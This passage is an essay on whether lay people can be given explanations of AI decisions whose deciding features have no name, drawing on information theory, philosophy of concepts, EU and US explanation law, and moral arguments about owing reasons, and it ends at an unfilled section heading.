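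How much length a given accuracy costs depends on how much pattern there is in the model's answers. Rao connects the trade-off to rate-distortion theory, which studies compression that tolerates errors. For a long list of yes-or-no answers with no pattern at all, a standard result in that theory gives the share of the full length needed for an error rate e:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

Getting 75% of the answers right takes about 19% of the full length, 90% takes 53%, and 99% takes 92%. These figures are for a worst case, in which the answers have no pattern. A useful model's answers do have patterns, since otherwise it could not predict anything about new patients.

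Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for models whose output changes smoothly. The argument relies on a table that divides each measurement into ranges and lists an output for every combination. With ten ranges per measurement, two measurements need 100 entries and twenty need 10²⁰. If real patients vary in only three independent ways, however, about 1,000 entries are enough. Some models can also be explained without a table. A weighted sum of twenty measurements can be explained by listing its twenty weights, so many inputs don't by themselves make a long explanation necessary.

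A patient may need an explanation that covers only eyes like hers. Rao proves that, at any given length, the best explanation for a small group of similar inputs has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation for all inputs. The further claim that explanations for a small group can be dramatically shorter is less secure, because the proof leaves out the space needed to record the model's outputs for that group. An explanation can also cover too little to be useful. "The model classes this photograph as female" is short and exactly right for one photograph, but it doesn't help anyone predict or dispute anything.

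The length of a description is also a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so a program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and the random choices made during training could in principle rebuild the finished network exactly. If a short formula generated those choices, the program would be far shorter than a list of the network's settings, but it would explain none of AlphaZero's moves. Asvin G. similarly objects that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, ignores how hard that program is to find and whether a concept opens up new questions.

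The compression argument rules out exact explanations shorter than the model's shortest description. It doesn't establish any of the four claims, because length doesn't determine whether people can understand something.

### Whether an untranslatable concept is still a concept

Donald Davidson challenged the idea of a concept beyond all human understanding in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued that we recognise something as language or thought by interpreting it, working out what the speaker believes and means against a background of beliefs we share. If we could not translate any of it, we would have no grounds for calling it a scheme of concepts. Applied to AI, this would mean that we have no evidence that anything completely untranslatable in a model is a concept.

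Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, defend the possibility that an AI system's outputs mean something that no human expression means. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease nobody had named, or something that doesn't fit categories like "disease" at all.

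They give two replies to Davidson. First, people might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently even though none of their own categories sorts things the same way. Second, Davidson's method might not apply to an AI system, because it requires beliefs and desires, which the system may not have. A failed translation would then reflect the limits of the method and would not show that the system's outputs were meaningless.

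Another reason to doubt that Davidson's argument settles the matter for AI is that a model's accuracy on new patients is evidence that it has found something real, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Schut and colleagues' transfer test also gives grounds for calling something a concept without translating it, because the learner can be a second machine. Davidson could reply, perhaps rightly, that what the model has found is useful information rather than thought, but that would bring the patient no closer to an explanation.

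Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* separates three ways a language could be strange to us in Cappelen and Dever's discussion. It might have odd predicates (words that sort things into groups), parts of speech unlike any of ours, or sentences that are neither true nor false. The standard example of an odd predicate is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. Eklund thinks some predicates like this might be too strange for people to learn in practice, but they would still sort things into groups, as "green" and "heavy" do.

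The retinal model belongs in this mildest group. It sorts photographs into two classes, and whatever features it uses can be treated as predicates of photographs. People can therefore collect examples with and without a given feature, which is how they would begin to teach any unfamiliar word. Eklund's more radical possibilities might matter for an AI system that invented its own language. No one has found such a language, and Eklund believes they are possible mainly because he thinks the arguments against them fail.

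Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with concepts we lack. Bridging means finding something we already have that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing it, but a listener can get most of what matters by treating it as "I am in pain". Integration means acquiring the concept ourselves. An easy way to attempt this is to define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the machine's red light flash". Anyone can then use the word correctly by watching the light, but a patient who hears that her retina is gloobish still doesn't know what the feature is.

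Talk of meaning may also be unnecessary. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), also by Cappelen and Dever, a sceptic called Alfred says he doesn't care whether a self-driving car knows there is a pedestrian, provided it changes course when the detector beeps. The book's reply is that we could also treat other people as obstacles to steer around, but we would lose something by it. This is a fair reply to Alfred's general attitude, but it doesn't show that any particular model has content. A patient can also use a model's test record to dispute a result without settling whether the model has content.

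### Kant and the form of a judgment

*Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective* (Seo, 2024) argues that the problem lies in the form of an AI judgment. Immanuel Kant classified judgments by quantity (about all things, some or one), quality (affirming, denying or ascribing a negative property such as "non-red"), relation (a plain statement, an if-then or an either-or) and modality (possible, actual or necessary). The form is usually clear from a person's sentence, but a network outputs only numbers.

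Suppose a network sorts pictures into cars, dogs and cats, and labels one picture "dog". It may have recognised a dog, or it may have ruled out a car and a cat, in which case it could be right without having any concept of a dog. Seo points out that highlighting the dog in the picture doesn't show which happened.

Seo's argument about modality concerns softmax, a calculation that many networks use at the last step to turn scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

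pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all the classes)

If "dog" scores 0 and "cat" scores 0.53, softmax gives 37% for "dog" and 63% for "cat". People read these figures as probabilities, so every answer looks like a judgment about what is possible. Seo objects that this happens even when the answer follows logically, such as when a network learns the rule "true if exactly one of the two inputs is true".

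The ambiguity is real, but it gives little support to any of the four claims. Every reading Seo considers is an ordinary sentence that a lay person can understand. The difficulty is choosing between them, and experiments can help. If the network confidently answers "dog" for teapots and chairs, it has probably learned something closer to "neither a car nor a cat" than to "dog".

Seo also draws on Kant's view that definitions of things like gold are never complete, since one person may define it by colour and another by its chemistry. In the June 2025 abstract, Seo concluded that a complete functional copy of a concept is "theoretically unattainable". In the current version, Seo claims only that no definitive test could confirm such a copy. This weaker claim is more defensible, but no definitive test could confirm that another person has the concept of gold either, and people still explain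 things to each other.

### Concepts people have already acquired

Some ideas are hard to find but easy to explain, which is some reason for optimism about lay explanations. Asvin G. describes the problem of the seven bridges of Königsberg, where people had tried and failed to find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained why they failed, with an argument that almost anyone can follow in a minute. Every time you enter a piece of land you must also leave it, so any piece of land that is not the start or end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. Königsberg had four pieces of land, all with an odd number of bridges (five, three, three and three), and at most two of them could be the start and end, so the walk was impossible.

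Hindu-Arabic numerals are an even better example because almost everyone learns them. Multiplying XLVII by MCXII in Roman numerals is laborious, while a child can learn to multiply 47 by 1,112. The newer notation also makes patterns easier to notice. For example, a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 741 add up to 12, so 741 is divisible by 3. In both cases, the concept was much harder to discover than it is to learn, which is a reason not to assume that whatever puzzles today's experts will always be beyond lay people.

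But the historical record is biased because it contains only the concepts that people managed to acquire. It shows that human concepts can change, but not that people can be taught every machine concept.

Teaching is also cheaper when teacher and learner share experience. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a few examples are enough to teach someone what an avocado is, whereas explaining a horse to people who have never seen one takes a long description of its anatomy and behaviour. This suggests measuring an explanation's length by

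K(concept | experience)

which is the length of the shortest description of the concept for someone who already has that experience. Rao's measure treats all audiences alike, but with this one an explanation can be short for an ophthalmologist and long for her patient. The patient can narrow the gap by looking at labelled photographs first. The claim about experts would require a gap that no amount of such experience could close.

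*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more recent reason for optimism. It proposes that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways because they all learn from the same reality. To compare two models, the researchers checked whether both treated the same items as close neighbours. More capable language models matched image models better, even though one kind had learned from text and the other from pictures. If such different systems converge, people may also represent the world in much the same way.

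The evidence for this is limited. The best match between language and image models scored about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. They also accept that other similarity measures could give different answers, that engineers tend to build systems that resemble people, and that a system built for one narrow task might not converge at all. Retinal models and Go programs are such systems.

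Agreement among machines also does not show that people share their concepts, since several networks could converge on a concept that people lack. Such convergence would be good evidence that the concept reflects something real rather than a quirk of one model.

### What concepts are for

All of these arguments assume that the model has a concept to explain, but it may not. In recent work, Asvin G. argues that human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts because human computation is weak. People can't search through thousands of cases, so they look for an idea that shortens the search. A machine that can search through them may not need such an idea.

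In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Their ideas reduced the problem to 1,482 arrangements, which the computer took more than a thousand hours to check. Mathematicians accepted the result reluctantly, although they did not doubt the computer's accuracy. In 1997 another team cut the number of arrangements to 633, which is still far too many to survey. There may be no single further idea behind those 633 checks to explain.

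Concepts also save data. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, analyse a farmer who wants to learn how two fertilisers affect his crops. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can try them together and learn about both at once. If he doesn't, he treats them as unrelated. When each effect and the random error in a trial all have a variance of 1, and the two effects have a correlation of ρ, their formula for the average uncertainty that one trial removes becomes

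(1 + ρ)² / (2 × (2 + ρ))

With ρ at 0.8, one trial removes 58% of the uncertainty. For a farmer who treats the effects as unrelated, ρ is 0 and one trial removes 25%. The advantage shrinks with more trials.

| Trials | Uncertainty removed without the concept | Uncertainty removed with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 83% | 87% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.1% |

Davies and Sankar prove that the value of the concept disappears as the data become unlimited. In some cases the value rises at first, because a farmer with very few trials can't yet make full use of what he knows. Davies and Sankar also report a related experiment in Uganda, where farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received data alone. So concepts can help lay people with practical judgments, even when the same information is available without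 them.

A network trained on over a million photographs may be like the farmer with 100 trials. It could learn thousands of separate associations without needing the idea that connects them. If so, there may be no concept to translate, and none of the four claims would apply, since each is about a concept that people fail to grasp. The patient would then be like the applicant whose lender adds up 5,000 facts.

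However, a machine that could do without concepts may still have them. AlphaZero had vast numbers of games and a powerful search, yet McGrath and colleagues could read many familiar chess concepts from its internal numbers. A network has a limited number of settings, so a reusable idea can save space even when data are plentiful. Davies and Sankar's result also applies to someone who can choose what to test and keep testing indefinitely. Medical data are always limited, especially for rare diseases, where a concept might help a model most.

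### What would count as evidence

Before testing any of the four claims, researchers need a compact concept that has passed the transfer test with a second machine. Otherwise, a lesson might fail only because the judgment is a sum of many terms. Once they have such a concept, they could teach it to people and look for the following results.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
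| No human could grasp it | Other machines learn it easily, but people from many backgrounds never improve, even with years of practice and good instruments | One person learns to apply it to new cases |
| Experts could, but lay people could not | Experts learn it, while beginners stop improving at a lower level even after the same training | Beginners catch up with the experts |
| Only long training would work | Everyone improves, but slowly, under every teaching method anyone has tried | A short lesson brings beginners to the same level |
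| People could not put it into words | People who learned it from examples write instructions, and readers of the instructions do no better than before | The instructions alone help a new group |

In each test, people should judge new cases without seeing the model's answer, and the researchers should include a control group.

The claim that no human could grasp a concept is almost impossible to confirm. A single successful learner would refute it, but a thousand failures might only mean that nobody had found the right way to teach the concept, as was once the case with chick sexing.

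For the retina, Delavari and colleagues found some evidence against the claim about experts. Their untrained volunteers did as well as the ophthalmologists after the same short lesson, though the lesson covered only the few features that researchers had found. The claim is untested for AlphaZero's concepts because Schut and colleagues taught only grandmasters. A reasonable first test would be to give club players the same puzzles and as much practice as they wanted.

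## What courts and statutes require of an explanation

In some places, the law entitles a rejected applicant to a letter explaining the decision, even though researchers haven't settled whether people could learn the model's concepts. Some rules require the company to name what decided the case. Others require it only to describe how it made the decision, which it may be able to do even if the deciding feature has no name.

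### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

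Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that it did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

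An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the explanation was sufficient. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to say what the agency should give her. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

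The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. For the same reason, a company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

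The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such explanations can leave a mistake in her record hidden, but the Court noted that Article 15 separately entitles her to see and check her data.

Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain a decision. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person affected by the decision may see.

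Every feature in CK's case had a name, such as her date of birth, address or sex, so the Court did not have to consider unnamed features. The judgment supports two readings. On the narrower reading, the company has to identify the data it used and describe what it did with them, so "we used your photograph" would meet part of the requirement. On the broader reading, a hidden feature that decided the case is one of the principles the company actually applied, so the company can't comply without describing it. The Court's wording about "which" data the company used favours the narrower reading, but its concern that people should understand the reasons for a decision favours the broader one.

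A company can't easily avoid these duties by buying its scores from someone else. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR's wording may also change, as the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including to Article 22. Anyone relying on these rights should check the current text.

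### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the text as of July 2026. A person has this right if an organisation made a decision about her based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

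*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, notes that Annex III includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It interprets the Article 86 right to an explanation as covering any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. On this reading, the right covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

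A retinal model that a clinic uses for diagnosis would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Article 86 could therefore entitle someone to an explanation from her insurer but not from her eye doctor, even if both used the same photograph.

It is unclear when the right takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that date, the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so people appear to have been able to use it since August. But because the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, a company could argue that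 no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation before then.

Existing systems may remain exempt for longer. If a company started using a high-risk system before those rules apply, the amended Act covers it only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that adopted its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

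### Principal reasons in American credit law

American law requires something more definite. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons even if she can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

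The American rule therefore allows a lender to cite a reason whose relevance is unexplained, provided that the reason has a name. A lender could truthfully cite "age of automobile" without knowing why older cars predict missed payments, but it could not cite an unidentified feature inside a neural network.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied the rule to complex algorithms in a 2022 circular. It took the position that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders who use a second, simpler method to explain a model's output must be able to check that method's accuracy. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), issued in September 2023, added that lenders may not just tick the nearest item on a sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit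 limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the circular on complex algorithms. Under the notice, as quoted in Reg Report's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025), the Bureau is not to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

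The circulars were general statements of policy and did not bind lenders by themselves, so lenders still have a duty to give principal reasons after the withdrawal. The CFPB did not dispute the circulars' reasoning in its notice, and a court could still reach the same conclusions from the Act and the regulation. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to fear the federal regulator.

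### A letter about 5,000 weak facts

The two cases that follow are invented, and the conclusions about them are analysis, not settled law. The first concerns the lender that adds up 5,000 weak facts and has rejected an applicant whose score is two standard deviations below average. In the EU, it could write something like this:

> A computer program refused your application without a person looking at it. It used two years of payments from your bank account. From these it worked out 5,000 facts, such as how often you buy petrol, and added up the small amounts they counted for and against you. No single fact or small group of facts explains most of your low score. However, we would have accepted you if the eight facts listed below had been average. You can ask us for your data, tell us your view and have a member of staff review the decision.

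This letter should satisfy the CJEU's test, since it describes the actual procedure, identifies the data and includes the kind of comparison the Court suggested. The full list of 5,000 weights would probably fail. A letter attributing the decision to her "spending habits" would be shorter but riskier. Such a broad heading can look important purely by chance, and if it did, the letter would not describe any principle the lender had applied.

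The American letter must give the principal reasons. If the facts differ in importance, the lender can list the four that counted most against her. One method the commentary accepts is to choose the factors on which she fell furthest below the average applicant. A letter based on that method would be lawful even though the four facts together explain little of her low score.

If every fact adds or subtracts exactly one point, however, that method produces a tie among thousands of adverse facts. The lender could pick four at random, and each would have counted against the applicant, but calling them the principal reasons would be false. A letter saying there were no principal reasons would be honest but would not give the applicant what the regulation requires. A court might tolerate a random choice, since the commentary allows various methods. Otherwise the lender needs a different model,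 even though every fact in this one has an ordinary name.

### A letter about a photograph of the eye

In the second case, a life insurer in the EU asks applicants for a retinal photograph. A network turns the photograph into a risk score, and the insurer charges more for scores above 100. One applicant scores 110, and nobody knows which features produced that score.

The insurer is using the photograph as health data, and Article 22 of the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. If she has consented, the insurer might consider the sentences in the table for its letter.

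| Sentence | Could the insurer write it? |
|---|---|
| "We used the photograph of your right eye taken on 3 March." | Yes. It has to tell her which data it used. |
| "Our system gave the photograph a score of 110, and we charge more above 100." | Yes. This describes the system's role. |
| "The photograph shows damage to your blood vessels." | Only with evidence that her score depended on such damage. |
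| "The area around the optic disc affected your score most." | Yes, if tests support it, but this gives a location and not a reason. |
| "Your score mostly reflects your age." | Yes, if true, and leaving it out could mislead her. |
| "You would have paid less if each pixel had been slightly lighter or darker." | This may be accurate, but she could not make sense of it. |

The first two sentences might be enough under the narrower reading of the GDPR, but under the broader reading the insurer could not lawfully leave the decision to this network until somebody had worked out what it responds to.

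If an underwriter looks at the score and makes a real decision, Article 86 may apply instead. The insurer would then also have to explain what the underwriter did and which other facts mattered, such as smoking. The insurer could describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without knowing the network's concepts. An applicant could argue that the deciding feature is a main element, but the article doesn't require the insurer to explain how the system reached its output.

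Article 86 mostly does not address this difficulty. It does give the applicant enough to check that the photograph is hers, ask for another one to be scored, or question whether the underwriter considered anything except the score. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, goes further. It calls for explanations to cover how the company used the information and how it reached the specific outcome, and for official guidelines. If the guidelines adopted that standard, the insurer's letter would probably fail to meet it.

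The gap matters because a hidden feature may be unlawful to use. EU insurers may not charge men and women different premiums for the same new policy, yet a network can detect a person's sex from an image of the retina. If men had died earlier in the insurer's data, the network could have learned to give men higher scores. The insurer could then send a man a truthful letter that didn't mention his sex, because nobody at the company had noticed its effect. He could not detect this from his own letter, but the insurer or a regulator could look for it by comparing the scores of men and women with similar health.

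## What is owed to the person judged when the reason has no name

An insurer that charges an applicant more because of a retinal photograph could probably write a lawful letter explaining the price without saying which feature of the eye raised it. Whether the insurer morally owes the applicant more than that depends on the purpose of giving reasons.

Suppose a public health service runs a heart attack prevention programme with 1,000 places and 5,000 applicants. It gives the places to the applicants who a network predicts, from retinal photographs, will benefit most. A trial found that choosing this way prevents 50 heart attacks over five years, while choosing by the doctors' usual checklist prevents 40. One applicant would have qualified under the checklist, but the network gives her a low score because of a single compact feature. The feature counts as a concept because a second network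 does better after learning it, but nobody has managed to see it or say what it is.

### Reasons as something to act on

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, as Buijsman explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). People need to know the rules they live under so that they can plan how to reach their goals and later hold someone to account for mistakes or unfairness. On this view, influence over a decision matters even if it would not change the result.

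A reason can help an applicant plan even if she can't change the feature behind it. If a service refused her for being too young, she would know to apply again in a few years. When the feature has no name, she can't tell whether the refusal is permanent. The service could still help her plan by telling her how often people's scores change from year to year.

To challenge the refusal, she can check that the photograph is hers and ask for a new one, but she can't argue that the feature has nothing to do with her heart. Buijsman points out that people may accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, which they can't do with only the data and an accuracy figure. Ordinary medical expertise creates a milder version of this problem. A patient who can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning can ask a second cardiologist to check it, but no specialist could do that for this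 applicant.

A less demanding remedy is to publish the system's goals, accuracy and biases, and how well people oversee it. Buijsman accepts that this helps people oppose a system as a whole. But the applicant may think that the system is good and that it made a mistake in her case.

### Reasons as a check on power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar starts with the unequal power of those who decide who gets a visa or a loan. They shape applicants' prospects, and applicants can't do the same to them. Lazar thinks good results are not normally enough to make this power acceptable. The decision-maker must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. Both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether officials meet them.

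Lazar illustrates this with a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell whether you're dealing with a constable or a stranger. He concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole community, not only to the person they refuse, because the community authorises their power. They need not explain every decision, provided they could do so on request, and explaining the whole system may be enough.

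The health service could do much of this without a name for the feature. It could show who approved the network, which photographs its developers used for training and who answers for its errors. Lazar also wants to know whether a decision is robust, meaning that a slightly different input or an equally good model would have led to the same decision. The service could photograph the applicant's eye ten times, train ten more networks and report how often she would have got a place.

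Two of Lazar's other requirements are harder to meet. Officials must treat like cases alike, but two applicants who look the same to every doctor may differ in the nameless feature, and citizens can't judge whether that difference ought to matter. Officials should also decide for the right reasons, and a correlation may not be one. Lazar compares relying on opaque models to following a horoscope and doing well by luck. Someone who does this is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices knowing why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to the health service, because a trial supports its choice. Citizens can therefore know why the service relies on the network, even though they don't know why the network ranks one person above another.

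Lazar is more tolerant of opaque medical treatments because trials can measure whether they work, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The programme also has a trial, but an official allocating 1,000 places does not act for any one applicant. A feature with no name is therefore easier to accept in a diagnosis than in a decision about who goes without treatment.

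### A rule that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two obstacles to understanding a model, as Pamuk explains in *Beyond Transparency*. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and complex for a person to inspect. It is nonintuitive if people can inspect a rule but the relationship it describes doesn't fit anything they know. Pamuk's example of a nonintuitive model is a child protection system that rates a child as high-risk because of a parent's postcode or shopping habits.

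The lender's sum of 5,000 familiar facts is inscrutable in practice, although each fact makes sense. A machine-only concept is nonintuitive. It is compact by definition, so once researchers have isolated it, the service might be able to print the whole rule on one line. For example, the rule could be to multiply four of the network's internal numbers by four weights, add up the results and refuse anyone below 2.0. The applicant could confirm that her total was 1.6 and still know nothing about her eye. (Until researchers isolate the concept, the network around it is inscrutable as well, so she faces both obstacles.)

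She is worse off than the parent, who can check the postcode and argue that it is unfair to judge a family by where it lives. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a formula for ranking kidney patients that is simple and fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who read the formula would rightly trust it less, but they could object only because they know what a red sports car is. If the network's feature were just as irrelevant, people could read its four published weights and see no reason to object.

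Disclosure doesn't make a nonintuitive rule intelligible. Pamuk adds that it makes the public dependent on experts who can interpret what officials publish. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk to children reported to its welfare service, but researchers still disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Others found disparities in its predictions that had less effect only because staff distrusted the predictions. According to Pamuk, no democratic process has resolved the disagreement. Those researchers at least had data with familiar meanings, such as court and jail records. If a tool relied on a feature with no name, experts would not know what the feature represented.

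### Doubts about a general right

Some philosophers deny that people have a general right to an explanation. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve an important moral purpose.

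The applicant's case suggests how each complaint might apply. If the service scored the wrong photograph, she needs a correction and can do without an explanation. If she is at risk of a heart attack, treatment would help her more than knowing why other people were treated first. And no one can explain the feature behind her score, because no one understands it.

The obvious reply to the last complaint is that the service chose to use the network when it could have kept its checklist. A lender that shreds its records can't tell applicants why it refused them, but this inability doesn't excuse the lender. A right to reasons may imply a duty not to make decisions one can't explain.

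But going back to the checklist would mean ten more heart attacks. Buijsman discusses several writers who think that reliability matters most. Alex John London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can harm patients. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes, without understanding the model. Durán and Jongsma count expert knowledge as part of reliability. On Buijsman's reading, they would reject a program that rated criminality from faces even if it did well in tests, because experts don't consider faces a reliable sign of it. Their view is less clear for a retinal feature on which experts have no opinion.

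Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final choice. In one experiment he cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and put in less effort. In another, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right only 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people who had no help. Evidence that explanations would solve this problem is limited. Lists of important features make little difference, though in a few studies explanations designed for the task reduced over-reliance.

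These experiments don't count against the health service, because its network decides alone and its trial measured heart attacks directly. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. But he also argues that people who know the reasoning behind decisions can help correct it, and this argument applies here. If the feature misled the network about people with early cataracts, the trial's average could hide the error, and the applicants affected would not know enough to point it out.

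### Human reasons are unreliable too

Sceptics also ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people don't. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If officials also invent their reasons without realising it, the applicant may lose less than she thinks when a network replaces those officials.

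Peters replies that people who give a reason often regulate their later thoughts and actions to match it. For example, an official who tells an applicant she was refused because she already takes heart drugs will probably feel bound to treat the next such applicant the same way, and colleagues can hold him to it. If software writes a plausible reason for a network's score, that reason does not affect the network's next score. Peters claims only that self-regulation sometimes makes human decisions more transparent. It also comes too late for the first applicant, since the reason she was given may still have been invented.

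Lazar answers the same doubt by pointing out that officials can explain how they reached a decision without analysing their private motives. They can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike. He agrees that organisations could in principle give similar explanations of algorithmic decisions. His reply defends human decisions but gives the applicant no reason to prefer them to algorithmic ones.

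### Good reasons that were not the model's own

If the service can't explain the feature, it might offer a justification instead. Babic and colleagues distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that make an act right. An American appeal judge, for example, usually reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what drove the decision. They argue that a patient low in a kidney queue similarly needs a morally acceptable reason for their position, such as other patients' greater need or better chances of survival. Explaining how the algorithm works would not give the patient such a reason.

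The health service could tell the applicant that it gives places to the people likely to benefit most, and that the network predicts this better than the checklist. That would be honest, and she could judge whether the principle was fair, but she would not learn what made her score low.

It could also tell her that her blood pressure is normal and that she already exercises. These might be good grounds for refusing her, but another applicant with the same blood pressure and habits may have got a place. If the service presented them as the cause of her refusal, it would mislead her. Babic and colleagues accept that a misleading account is a worse justification.

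A skilled official could find respectable reasons for refusing almost anyone. As a safeguard, the service could give reviewers the applicant's file without the result, then ask some to justify refusing her and others to justify accepting her. If both cases looked equally good, the official's justification would not have shown that refusing her was right.

The comparison with an appeal judge also has limits. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, whatever reasons the trial judge gave. Similarly, the network's feature could be a stand-in for the applicant's sex, and a justification written afterwards might hide this. Babic and colleagues still see value in requiring justifications, because these give others something to scrutinise, make decision-makers stop and think, and show respect for the person refused. But they warn that justifications can also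 merely placate people.

### Answering for the whole system

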